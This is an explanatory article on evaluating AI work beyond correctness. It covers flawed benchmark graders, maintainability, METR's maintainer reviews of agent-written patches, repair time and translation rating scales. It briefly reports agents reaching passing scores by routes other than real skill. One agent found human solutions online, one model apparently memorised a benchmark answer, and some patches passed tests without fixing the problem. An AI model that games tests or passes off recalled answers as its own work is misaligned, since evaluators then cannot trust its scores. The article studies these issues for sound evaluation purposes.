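# Measuring the quality of AI work beyond correctness

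## What a correctness score records and what it leaves out

A benchmark for AI models is a set of tasks and a method for scoring the models' output. Most benchmarks score correctness. A program compares the output with a known answer, or runs tests on it, and marks it right or wrong. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants. Of these, 81.3% based at least part of the score on exact matching with a stored answer, and 13% on human ratings.

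People who use the work also care about qualities other than correctness. A manager wants a report that colleagues can update next quarter, and a software team wants code that the next programmer can change without breaking it. Such qualities are harder to measure than correctness, and researchers have made the most progress on measuring them in software.

A small programming task shows what is at stake. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, present it as a sample from a benchmark made by the coding company Cognition. The tasks and grading criteria come from maintainers, the people responsible for a software project who decide which changes go into it. This project, jsonschema, is written in the language C++ and prints warnings from many places in its code. The task is to send all of them through one new helper function, `LOG_WARNING()`, which adds the prefix "warning:"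 and writes to standard error, the channel that programs reserve for problems. Some warnings run over several lines. In simplified form, the maintainer wanted those to look like this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n"
              << "second line\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8, the highest-scoring model when Cognition published the benchmark in June 2026, consistently wrote this instead:

```cpp
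LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr << "second line\n";
```

In C++, `std::cerr` writes to standard error, and the `LOG_WARNING()` helper currently does too, so both versions print identical output to the same place. A behavioural test, which runs the program and inspects its output, can't tell them apart. The difference appears only when someone changes the helper, say to send warnings to a log file. If the whole message goes through `LOG_WARNING()`, all of it moves to the file. In Claude's version, only the opening line moves. The rest, written directly to `std::cerr`, stays on the screen, and a programmer has to find and fix every such place by hand. The maintainer therefore made the single-call form a blocker, a criterion whose failure alone makes the work unacceptable.

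The task text asks for the helper wherever the code prints a warning, and the later lines are part of the warning. But it doesn't mention multi-line messages, so one could object that the maintainer is enforcing an unwritten rule. Calling the helper again for each line would have repeated the prefix, so the shortcut is an easy mistake. Whether a competent contributor should have inferred the requirement is a matter of judgment. Ordinary tests raise the same question when they check for requirements the task doesn't state, and such tests have distorted many scores.

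### How an automated grader works

An automated grader is a program that scores an output without human judgment. Much of the field has followed the pattern of the grader in *SWE-bench*, a benchmark introduced by Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023). They began with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes that a reviewer either accepts, or "merges", or sends back) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request) and changed the project's tests. Then they ran those tests before and after each change, and kept only the pull requests that made at least one failing test pass. That left 2,294 tasks.

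For each task, the model receives the issue, which averages 195 words, and the repository, which contains all the project's files as they stood before the fix. It returns a patch, which is a list of lines to add, remove or change. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. The fail-to-pass tests failed on the old code and must now pass, which is taken as proof that the issue is resolved. The pass-to-pass tests passed before and must still pass. A typical task has about 51 pass-to-pass tests, which check for regressions, meaning changes that break something that worked before.

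A task counts as resolved only if every test passes. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out that a partial fix, a fix that breaks something else, and an attempt that produces no valid patch all receive a score of zero.

Jimenez and colleagues explain that they chose such tasks because a benchmark has to be hard for models and easy to verify, and code that comes with tests is both. Running the tests takes few resources and is repeatable, and for a time the scores tracked progress well. In 2023, the best model resolved 1.96% of the tasks. The weakness is that a developer wrote each task's tests to confirm one particular fix, but the benchmark uses them to judge every possible fix right or wrong.

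### Errors in both directions

A false positive is work that a grader passes even though it fails the standard the grader is meant to check, and a false negative is work that meets the standard but that the grader rejects.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a false positive from Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to change how Django sends a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used only a text password, so 25 patches passed without converting the password to text, though they would fail if it were stored as a number. Yu and colleagues used language models to write stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks screened by human reviewers. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed, or 19.78%, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. (An agent is an AI model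 that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor.) Some of those rejections may be mistakes because models wrote the tests, although Yu and colleagues included a step to loosen any test that was tied too closely to the original fix.

False negatives have drawn more attention, largely because of two audits by OpenAI. To create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept the 500 that looked sound. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, gives an earlier estimate that 5–10% of those 500 tasks still had errors. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) suggests a higher share. OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs, and they found material flaws in 59.4% of them. That percentage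 applies only to these hard tasks, but it amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, even if every unaudited task is sound.

The flaws were mostly of two kinds. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the issue didn't specify. In one task, the issue was a request for pylint, a code-checking tool, to show type information in its diagrams. The tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a working solution that used any other name failed at the import, before its behavior was tested. In another 18.8%, the tests covered functionality missing from the description. For example, a task from the mathematics library sympy described one bug, but its tests came from a pull request that had fixed three.

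OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests were too strict, and others covered so little that incomplete fixes could pass. Some prompts were misleading, and others omitted requirements that nobody could reasonably infer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes an OpenLibrary task that called for one space while the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions failed.

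Later work on whole benchmarks reached similar figures. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had two language models read every task and flag those whose tests would reject some reasonable correct fix. Both models flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-Bench Pro. Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the Verified tests and regraded 2,186 failed patches on flagged tasks. This time, 61% passed. Some of these patches probably passed only because the tests were weaker, since 29% of comparable failures also passed when the researchers loosened the tests in the same way for tasks that neither model had flagged.

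Taken at face value, the loosened tests would raise leading agents' scores by up to 12 percentage points, while the stronger tests of Yu and colleagues lower them by an average of 14.56 points. These opposite errors can partly cancel in an overall score, but individual patches are still misgraded. The errors can also change rankings. When Yu and colleagues regraded 30 agents, all 30 changed places.

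*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) addressed such defects by repairing or removing 480 of the 731 public tasks. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the flagged tasks. The count is higher than OpenAI's partly because it includes 228 repaired tasks whose main defect was in the grading setup or its environment. Claude Opus 5 resolves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. Correctness on tasks of this type therefore nearly fails to distinguish the best models from one another, which makes it harder to ignore the other things users want from them.

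### Qualities outside the score

Even a flawless set of tests would pass both versions of the `LOG_WARNING()` patch. The grader is right to pass both if the score is meant to show that the program behaves as requested, but not if it is meant to show that a maintainer would accept the change. By the second standard, false positives are common. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing patches from agents of 2024 and 2025.

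The two warning patches differ in maintainability, which is how easily someone, especially someone else, can later correct, extend or adapt the work. A correctness score can also miss whether the work fits a purpose the user didn't state. A user who reports that a form crashes on one date presumably wants it to handle similar dates too, and a patch that handles only the reported date may pass the tests but disappoint the user. Restraint in scope means changing what the task needs and leaving the rest alone. A patch that also rewrites several unrelated files without breaking anything loses no points, but a reviewer has to read all of it. Missing documentation doesn't lower the score either when the grader only executes code.

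Two further qualities, consistency over repeated use and downstream effects, do not show in any single output. An average over many tasks can hide that a model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails at the same request. OpenAI found its 138 doubtful tasks only because it had run o3 on the benchmark 64 times. Downstream effects appear after delivery, in later work or in other people's results, and an automated grader finishes before they can occur.

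This also applies outside code. A translation can render each sentence accurately but use three different words for the same legal term, and a medical summary can contain only true statements but put the one the doctor needed where it is easy to miss.

### Three sources of the deployment gap

The deployment gap is the difference between what a benchmark score suggests and what happens when people use the system. It has at least three sources, and fixing one may not help with the others.

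The grader may check too little. For example, the Django test is weak, and nothing checks how the warning code is organised. More tests help with the first problem, but judging how code is organised takes a human or machine reader, or some way of observing what happens when the code changes.

The tasks may also be too well specified. Real requests are often vague and incomplete, and benchmark builders remove much of that vagueness to grade fairly. According to *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), people checked every task and added enough context to make it solvable. Scale AI's own page on the benchmark, also titled *SWE-Bench Pro*, describes experts writing a clear problem statement and a list of requirements for each task. A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, objects that these lists often disclose details of the solution that the tests do not check. Repairing false negatives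 can make tasks more explicit still, because the usual fix for an unstated requirement is to state it. Dan and colleagues made 119 repairs of this kind, most of which added a short note giving an exact value, name or ordering that the tests already enforced. Such repairs make the task fairer to the model but less like a real request. FrontierCode's builders instead wrote descriptions a third as long as SWE-Bench Pro's and left the agent to infer what the maintainer wanted. That approach relies more on the maintainer's judgment of what can be inferred.

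Finally, correctness scores usually leave out how people work with a model over time. In most benchmarks, a model gets one attempt and no feedback. METR notes that human developers usually revise their work after feedback, so it does not treat its result as a fixed limit on what the agents can do. A benchmark can therefore understate usefulness as well as overstate it. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) gives agents a series of substantial requests on code they wrote themselves, on the grounds that developers use agents this way. The agent then has to deal with any careless choice it made in an early step, whereas a one-step benchmark would have ended with a pass.

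### Validity and reliability

Two terms from measurement theory help distinguish these problems. Validity is how well a score supports the claim people base on it, and reliability is how closely a second measurement would agree with the first.

Bean and colleagues divide validity into several kinds, three of which correspond loosely to the three sources of the gap. Content validity is whether a test covers every important aspect of what it measures, and a grader that checks too little lacks it. Ecological validity is how relevant the test is to real settings; fewer than 10% of the benchmarks they reviewed used complete real-world tasks. Predictive validity is how well the score forecasts later performance. Only 53.4% of the articles they reviewed offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

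A score can also rise for reasons unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. SWE-bench tasks come from public code that models may have seen in training, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue did not explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly when Django had added it, so the pass is evidence of memory more than of engineering skill.

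Reliability is a different problem, which OpenAI's second audit illustrates. Two groups looked for the same defects in 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged as suspect. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, called 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Experienced engineers, five to a task, called 249 broken, or 34.1%. The figure of "about 30%" is a compromise between the two results. Reviewers also disagreed in Bean and colleagues' study, where two people coded the same 46 papers and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

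A measure can be reliable without being valid. In a stable computing environment, a test suite returns the same results for the `LOG_WARNING()` patches every time, but those results don't help a maintainer decide which to merge. A maintainer's opinion is much closer to what the project needs, but another maintainer might not share it. Moving beyond correctness therefore usually means giving up some reliability for validity, and evaluators who do so have to measure how much reliability they lose. Only 16% of the benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

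## Choosing which qualities to score

An evaluator can't score every quality a user might care about. Choosing among them is easier if the evaluator first identifies who will use the output, what that person will decide about it, and which defects would change that decision. The evaluator can then report the result as a yes-or-no verdict, a grade, or the time someone would need to repair the work.

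### From the user to the defects

*Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a benchmark built roughly this way by Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers. The user is a partner at a law firm, and the agent does the work of a junior lawyer. In one task, the agent receives the files on a fictional $458 million acquisition and must write a memo about contract clauses that take effect when a company changes hands. The partner must decide whether the memo is fit for the deal team and the board. A missed clause would change that decision, because it could alter the economics of the deal or come to light after closing. The task's rubric therefore lists 57 criteria on nine legal problems hidden in the files, and these criteria include the money at stake and the action to recommend.

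A lawyer who only wanted a list of contracts to read by hand would judge the same memo differently, because they would care about an omitted contract but hardly mind a wrong severity rating.

A client who commissions freelance work has to decide whether to accept the delivery and pay. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 freelance projects, such as animations and architectural designs, and has evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. The researchers first tried a detailed rubric for each project, but switched to a single overall judgment because a deliverable could satisfy the listed items and still fall below professional standards, particularly in design. A rubric suits a legal memo, whose required clauses can be listed in advance, better than a logo, which can look amateurish in too many ways to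 list.

Defects also differ in how much harm they do. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked other experts to rate the severity of failure in GPT-5 outputs that had lost a comparison with a professional's work. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", for mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis, and roughly another 26% were "bad", meaning unfit for use. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". Whether a user would accept those outputs depends on whether they want the best available version or need something adequate by noon.

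### Verdict, grade or repair time

A verdict is easy to interpret because it records a decision, such as whether the maintainer would merge the change or the client would pay for the work. But it reflects only what the decider notices. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes in which coding agents had tried to make software faster. Nine of them brought no significant gain or made the program slower. An evaluator who needs to know whether the work achieves its purpose has to measure that as well.

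Unlike a verdict or a SWE-bench score, a grade shows how close a failed attempt came. For its March 2026 study, METR had maintainers review human-written patches that their projects had already merged. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of them, but on average rated them about 90% of the way to mergeable. However, a user can't tell from a grade what to do. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report identifying eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, since either missing risk could force the firm to redo the analysis.

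Repair time is the time a competent person would need to make the output acceptable. Its advantage is that the user can compare it directly with the time needed to do the job unaided. Patwardhan and colleagues make a related calculation, for an expert who tries the model once and does the task personally if the result isn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the model's working time, R is the time to review its output, w is the model's win rate against professionals, and H is the time an expert needs without AI. Experts took 404 minutes on average, and reviewing an output took 109. With GPT-5's win rate of 39% and a few minutes of model time, the expected total is about 360 minutes, so using the model makes the expert only 1.12 times as fast.

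That formula has no term for repair. It adds the full 404 minutes for every losing output, although experts considered many of them usable. If the expert redid only the bad and catastrophic ones, about 18% of all outputs, the expected total would be roughly 185 minutes, so the estimate depends heavily on which outputs the evaluator decides must be redone. Mazeika and colleagues go further in one of their cost measures and treat a failed AI deliverable as infinitely expensive, so an animation that needs ten minutes of editing counts the same as an empty folder.

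Repair time is hard to measure reliably. SonarQube, a widely used program that checks code against a set of rules, estimates how long the violations it finds will take to fix. *On the accuracy of SonarQube technical debt remediation time* compared those estimates with the work of 65 novice developers on 15 projects and found them generally too high. Baldassarre (2020) reached the same conclusion in *On the diffuseness of technical debt items and accuracy of remediation time*. Timing real repairs gives better evidence, but someone has to pay for the repairs. Repair time is also a poor measure of danger, since a wrong dose in a medical summary takes seconds to correct but could harm a patient if nobody notices it.

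### METR's comparison of tests and review

The August 2025 *Research Update* from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reports both a verdict on AI work and the time needed to repair it. METR had two results that seemed hard to reconcile. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about half the time on METR's test tasks that take people an hour. But in METR's early 2025 trial, AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20% (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). METR suspected that automated tests were missing much of what makes code usable.

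The study used 18 issues from that trial: 15 from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with 8 million lines of code, and three from hypothesis, a Python project with 100,000 lines. The projects' developers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, averaging 1.3 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then attempted the issues as an agent with basic tools. METR ran the tests that the developers had written for their own solutions, which the agent had not seen, and excluded runs in which the agent found the human solution online.

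For the second measurement, METR staff picked one run per task at random and reviewed 15 of the 18 runs by hand. They judged whether the project could merge each pull request without substantial extra work. They looked for five failure modes, scored each 0 or 1, and counted a pull request as mergeable only if it had none.

The agent passed all the tests in 38% of runs (±19 percentage points). None of the 15 reviewed pull requests was mergeable.

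| Failure mode | Runs that failed the tests (11) | Runs that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or incorrect | 100% | 25% |
| Major parts lack adequate tests | 91% | 100% |
| Key documentation missing or below project standards | 89% | 75% |
| Problems with formatting, automated style checks or type declarations | 73% | 75% |
| Other code quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

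The documentation row leaves out two tasks that needed no documentation. The rates in the two columns are similar except for core functionality, so passing the tests gave little indication that the rest of the work was in order.

One of the passing runs added a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji. The function passed all 26 of the developer's test cases, and the reviewer considered it functionally identical to the human version. But the agent had written its own code for counting characters when the library already had a function for that, and had added needless input checks. The new tests, documentation and formatting also fell short. The reviewer estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these problems.

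The estimated repair time averaged 42 minutes across all 15 pull requests. For the four that had passed the tests, it averaged 26 minutes, about a third of the average time the original developers had needed for the whole job. The two averages imply about 48 minutes for those that had failed. Both groups received the same verdict, so only the repair time shows that an attempt that passed the tests was more useful to whoever had to finish it.

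These numbers are weak evidence. Only four of the reviewed runs had passed the tests, and even if half of all such pull requests were mergeable, four rejections in a row would happen one time in 16. METR later corrected its original chart, which had shown no uncertainty around the zero. METR's own staff reviewed each pull request against the human solution, and no maintainer of either project confirmed their verdicts. METR calls the repair times very rough and subjective, and they leave out the time a maintainer would spend reading the code and finding the problems.

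The instructions may account for some of the failures. The agent was told to run any formatting checks and to include its test scripts, but the prompt didn't mention the project's documentation. METR thought prompts written for each project might prevent some of these failures.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025, so its scores are out of date. The study design is still useful because it includes a test result, a list of defects, a verdict and a repair time for the same piece of work.

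### Why acceptance falls towards zero

A verdict that requires every quality at once is much stricter than a verdict on any single quality. If an agent meets each of five requirements 80% of the time, and its failures are independent, it meets all five in 33% of cases (0.8⁵). With 20 such requirements, the share falls to about 1%. The acceptance rate (the share of outputs that a qualified reviewer would use as delivered) would then be close to zero, even if each missing item took only two minutes to add.

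The effect also appears in legal work with current models. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) reports results from November 2026 on 120 unpublished tasks from Harvey's benchmark, which counts a task as complete only if the work meets every criterion. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.3% of the criteria but completed only 27.1% of the tasks. Harvey's public tasks have about 60 criteria each. If the unpublished tasks are similar and failures were independent, the model would have completed only about 10% of them. It probably completed more because failures cluster within tasks. For example, a model that misreads one contract fails several criteria in that memo and none in the next.

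The models also rank differently by criteria met than by tasks completed. Muse Ember is fifth by criteria and second by tasks, and Wonder Full is the reverse.

A rule this strict is fair only if each criterion could change the user's decision. Grupen and colleagues' argument is convincing for missing risks, but their rubrics also cover formatting, and a partner who found one heading out of place would presumably fix it and send the memo. An evaluator can avoid this distortion by failing work only for defects that would stop the user from using it, and reporting smaller defects separately, as a grade or as repair time.

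None of the 15 pull requests in METR's study was mergeable. Each had at least three of the five failures, so dropping any two of the requirements would not have changed the result.

### Whose standards to apply

Both projects in METR's study are large and mature, and METR acknowledges that many other projects need less documentation, testing and consistency. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Are LLMs not getting better?* describes accepting every AI-written change in a one-person project and dealing with the problems later. The commenter expects a big professional project would reject most of those changes, but makes more progress this way.

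Acceptance in ordinary use is far above zero. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that projects on the code-hosting site GitHub had merged 71% of 33,596 pull requests by coding agents. The rate ranged from 43% for GitHub's Copilot to 83% for OpenAI's Codex, and from 55% for performance work to 84% for documentation. These rates can't be fairly compared with METR's results, because developers choose which tasks to give an agent and can ask for corrections before merging. The variation does suggest that an acceptance rate means little without a description of the project and the kind of task.

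A deeper objection is that some of these standards exist to help human readers. If agents maintain the code, tidiness may matter less, because agents type faster than people, cost less and can hold more of a project in short-term memory. METR itself raises this possibility but considers it somewhat unlikely, because documentation, tests and clean code seem useful to anyone working on a project as it grows.

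Agents already do much of the upkeep on their own code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and found that the same agent wrote 69.6% of the later fixes. The odds that an agent's change needed a fix were 1.62 times those for human changes in the same projects.

The evidence so far is mixed on whether untidy code hinders coding agents. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) had AI models reorganise existing code without changing what it does. Medium-sized models broke well-structured code less often than badly structured code, but Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, showed no significant difference. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) tested the question more directly in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*. They prepared clean and messy versions of six projects, identical in behaviour, and had Claude Code attempt 33 tasks ten times on each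 version. The pass rate was the same, but on the clean code the agent used 7 to 8% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process and providers bill for) and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited.

Both researchers work for SonarSource, which makes SonarQube and would have gained more from finding that messy code makes agents fail, so the unchanged pass rate is more credible. However, each attempt started from a fresh copy, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an agent builds on its own untidy work for months. For single tasks like these, with an agent doing the upkeep, untidy code looks more like a source of higher running costs than a reason to reject the work.

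## Having reviewers rate each piece of work

Once an evaluator knows which qualities matter, the most direct way to score them is to ask qualified reviewers. In an absolute rating, the reviewer judges each output on its own against a standard. Most users also see a single draft and have to decide what to do with it.

*MQM-APE* (2024) gives an example of a machine translating a Chinese question as "Please ask, what is the order situation now?" "Please ask" looks like a literal translation of a polite phrase that opens a question in Chinese. One reviewer might simply reject the sentence, while another might give it 60 out of 100. A third, asked to annotate errors, would mark "Please ask" as a serious mistranslation and "situation" as slightly awkward.

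A numeric score shows degrees of quality that a verdict doesn't, but one reviewer may give a 60 to work that another would give a 75. Error annotation takes the most work and usually needs experts, but it shows where the problems are, so a second person can check the judgment.

### How METR set up its review

In March 2026, METR published the most careful study of verdicts on AI-written code. It investigated whether patches that pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified would satisfy the projects' maintainers. METR's own staff had judged the patches in its August 2025 study, but this time it recruited four active maintainers by email: two from scikit-learn, a machine learning library, one from Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one from pytest, a testing tool. Their projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the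 reviews as high quality, so they had no reason to rush.

The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by GPT-5 and four versions of Claude, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The counts for each model add up to 265 patches that had passed the tests, which leaves 31 that had failed. The maintainers also reviewed a random half of the original human solutions, 47 patches that the projects had already merged.

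METR uploaded all the patches to private copies of the projects on GitHub, restored to their state at the time of each issue. It deleted stray debugging files from the agents' patches because it had never told the agents to clean up. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the patches, but didn't know which ones, or that those had already been merged. This blinding was imperfect, since a maintainer might remember an old patch or recognise code typical of a language model.

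Each maintainer saw several solutions to the same issue, which could have made later reviews harsher. METR therefore sent the patches in waves, with no issue appearing twice in one wave, and checked whether acceptance changed from wave to wave. It found no sign of a change. The estimate was 1.6 percentage points per wave, with a standard error of 3.7.

METR asked the maintainers to review the patches as they normally would, with two exceptions. They had no automatic checks for style or broken tests, so METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. They also had to ignore any lack of new tests because the agents had not been told to write them, and this exception favoured the agents.

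For each patch, the form asked for:

- a decision to accept or to request changes, with written comments
- the main reason for a rejection: faulty core functionality, damage to other code, or poor code quality
- progress towards a mergeable patch, from 0 to 100%
- the time the review took, and the time the maintainer would need to write a proper patch from scratch
- confidence in the decision, from 1 to 10.

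A form like this takes the reviewer little extra work after reading the piece, and it lets the evaluator check later whether the result depends on using a yes-or-no verdict.

### Normalising by human reference work

As the previous section mentioned, the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. Without that figure, a reader would probably compare the agents with a perfect score, which human work that the same projects had merged didn't reach either. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

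adjusted acceptance = 34% ÷ 68% = 50%

A model whose patches the maintainers accept 34% of the time scores half as well as the human reference patches. The test scores need no adjustment, because every human patch passes the tests.

The division corrects for maintainers who reject good patches, but it assumes that they never accept bad ones. Suppose maintainers reject 32% of acceptable patches because of taste or inattention, and never accept a bad one. An observed acceptance rate of 34% then means that 50% of the model's patches were acceptable. If maintainers also accept 10% of the bad patches, the same observed rate means that only about 41% were acceptable.

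The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. The true human acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 80%, which would put the adjusted score in the example between 43% and 62%. METR's published error margins don't include this uncertainty.

It is also unclear why maintainers rejected 32% of the human patches. Only scikit-learn had two maintainers in the study, and METR split its patches between them, so no two people judged the same patch. The rejections could reflect disagreement between maintainers, one person's inconsistency, or standards that have risen since the project merged the code. Many of the rejected patches seem to have fallen only slightly short, since maintainers rated about 85% of all the human patches as at least 80% of the way to mergeable.

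### What the maintainers decided

After the adjustment, the models' average score was 24.2 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automated grader (standard error 2.7), compared with a raw gap of 34.9 points. These figures imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of the issues, and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. That means maintainers accepted roughly two in five of the AI patches that had passed the tests, compared with two in three of the human ones.

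The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. A single maintainer judged all the pytest patches, so the study can't show whether the agents did worse on that project or the reviewer was stricter.

These figures count every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. Correcting for that rate barely changed the results. However, METR hadn't chosen the patches at random, and OpenAI's audits found many tests that reject working solutions, so the true gap is probably somewhat smaller.

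The reasons for rejection differed by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests without fixing the problem. They accepted only slightly more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but on many issues where the older model had failed the tests, Claude Opus 4's patches were rejected only for code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then mainly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was much worse than that of the Claude models. The gap between passing the tests and being accepted is partly about correctness, since some rejected patches didn't work or broke something else that the tests didn't cover.

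METR tested whether the maintainers were rejecting good patches over minor problems by counting a patch as a success if the maintainer put it more than 80% of the way to mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard. The raw gap shrank from 34.9 to 23.8 points, so about a third of it came from patches that were nearly good enough, and the rest from patches with more serious shortcomings.

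METR also expressed the difference in terms of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes 50% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. Both figures are rough because SWE-bench tasks vary little in length, so METR had to extrapolate.

### Whether acceptance improves more slowly

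The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score, but the difference has a standard error of 5.5 points and is not significant at the 5% level. If it is real, benchmark scores overstate the rate of progress as well as the current level. When METR left out GPT-5 and kept only models that had led the field on release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

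*Are LLMs not getting better?* drew a stronger conclusion from the same merge rates: models had not improved at programming for more than a year. METR's straight-line fit contradicts this. Its raw and adjusted results together imply that adjusted acceptance rose by about 18 points a year, while test scores rose by about 28. With five models, though, much of the result depends on which line is fitted and which models are included. One reader of the post noted that the sample mixes developers' flagship models with lesser ones.

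### How far the results carry

The human solutions changed only about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in METR's August 2025 study, so the results are limited evidence about large features. They also come from one benchmark and one agent setup. As in its earlier study, METR thinks better prompts could resolve many of the complaints.

The missing automatic checks matter because contributors normally fix the formatting problems these checks flag before a person looks at the patch. More importantly, the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while most of the human patches had presumably been revised. The results therefore don't show how the two would compare after a round of comments. METR suggests measuring how long agents and people take to produce an acceptable patch, which would settle that comparison.

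Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, dates from September 2025, and models have improved greatly since. No published study appears to have repeated the review with models released in 2026. Data from ordinary use are plentiful, but they measure acceptance rather than quality. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) reports that field studies have found that projects accept agents' pull requests less often than human ones, even when the same developers submit both. Its summary also lists the most common reasons for rejection, and only one of them, a failing build or failing tests, is about the quality of the work. The others are that reviewers abandon the pull request or that someone has already submitted the same change.

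Whether reviewers accept a piece of work also depends on the project's habits. *Merged, Not Measured* found that projects which had merged at most 40% of their earlier agent pull requests accepted 33% of agents' performance fixes, while projects that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. Some of those projects may have received better fixes. But among fixes by GitHub's Copilot that people merged or rejected without comment, the merged and rejected ones were alike in the size of the change, the length of the description and the claims in it. They differed in how welcoming the project had been to agents. To learn about the models rather than the projects, an evaluator has to give the same reviewers work from every model, as METR did.

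### Numerical scales

A scale needs anchors, which are descriptions of what particular scores mean. Without them, reviewers invent their own. Translation researchers have tested this most thoroughly, because WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, has used human ratings to compare systems for two decades.

*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz et al., 2026) compares two versions of a 0–100 scale for rating translations. The older version has a slider with four marks, from "Broken/Nonsense" at 0 to "Perfect" at 100. The newer one moves in steps of five, and its descriptions state how much work a translation still needs, so the score is close to an estimate of repair time. A translation at 65–80 needs light proofreading, one at 45–60 is usable only after substantial revision, and one below 25 needs complete retranslation.

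With the newer version, the scores that two professional translators gave the same translation differed by 13.4 points on average, down from 15.9. The translators also marked more errors and took 167 seconds per passage, up from 151. Zouhar and colleagues changed the tutorial and the interface along with the anchors, so the anchors may account for only part of the improvement. A 13-point difference is still large for two professionals who have read the same text and instructions.

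Even with good anchors, scores depend on how the work is presented. In a larger experiment, Zouhar and colleagues had translators score ten sets of Japanese translations, nine by machines and one by professional human translators. Each translator saw one translation at a time for some documents and two side by side for others. Every set scored 5 to 11 points higher when translations were shown side by side, although it came from the same machine or person in both conditions. When translations were shown one at a time, first and fifth place were only 5 points apart. A score of 80 from one evaluation therefore can't be compared with a score of 80 from another.

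Human reference work helps here too. The human translations' score rose along with the others, from 75.5 to 81.2, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 80.4 to 85.4. As a percentage of the human score, Gemini's result barely changed, from 106% in the first condition to 105% in the second. The adjustment worked less well for the weakest system, which went from 77% to 85%. Gemini's results also show that a model can score above 100%, so human reference work is a baseline rather than an upper limit.

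### Marking and weighting errors

In error annotation, reviewers record each fault they notice, on the premise that any overall score depends on those faults anyway. The best-known scheme is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which European research projects developed for translation. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) gave it the form that later evaluations adopted.

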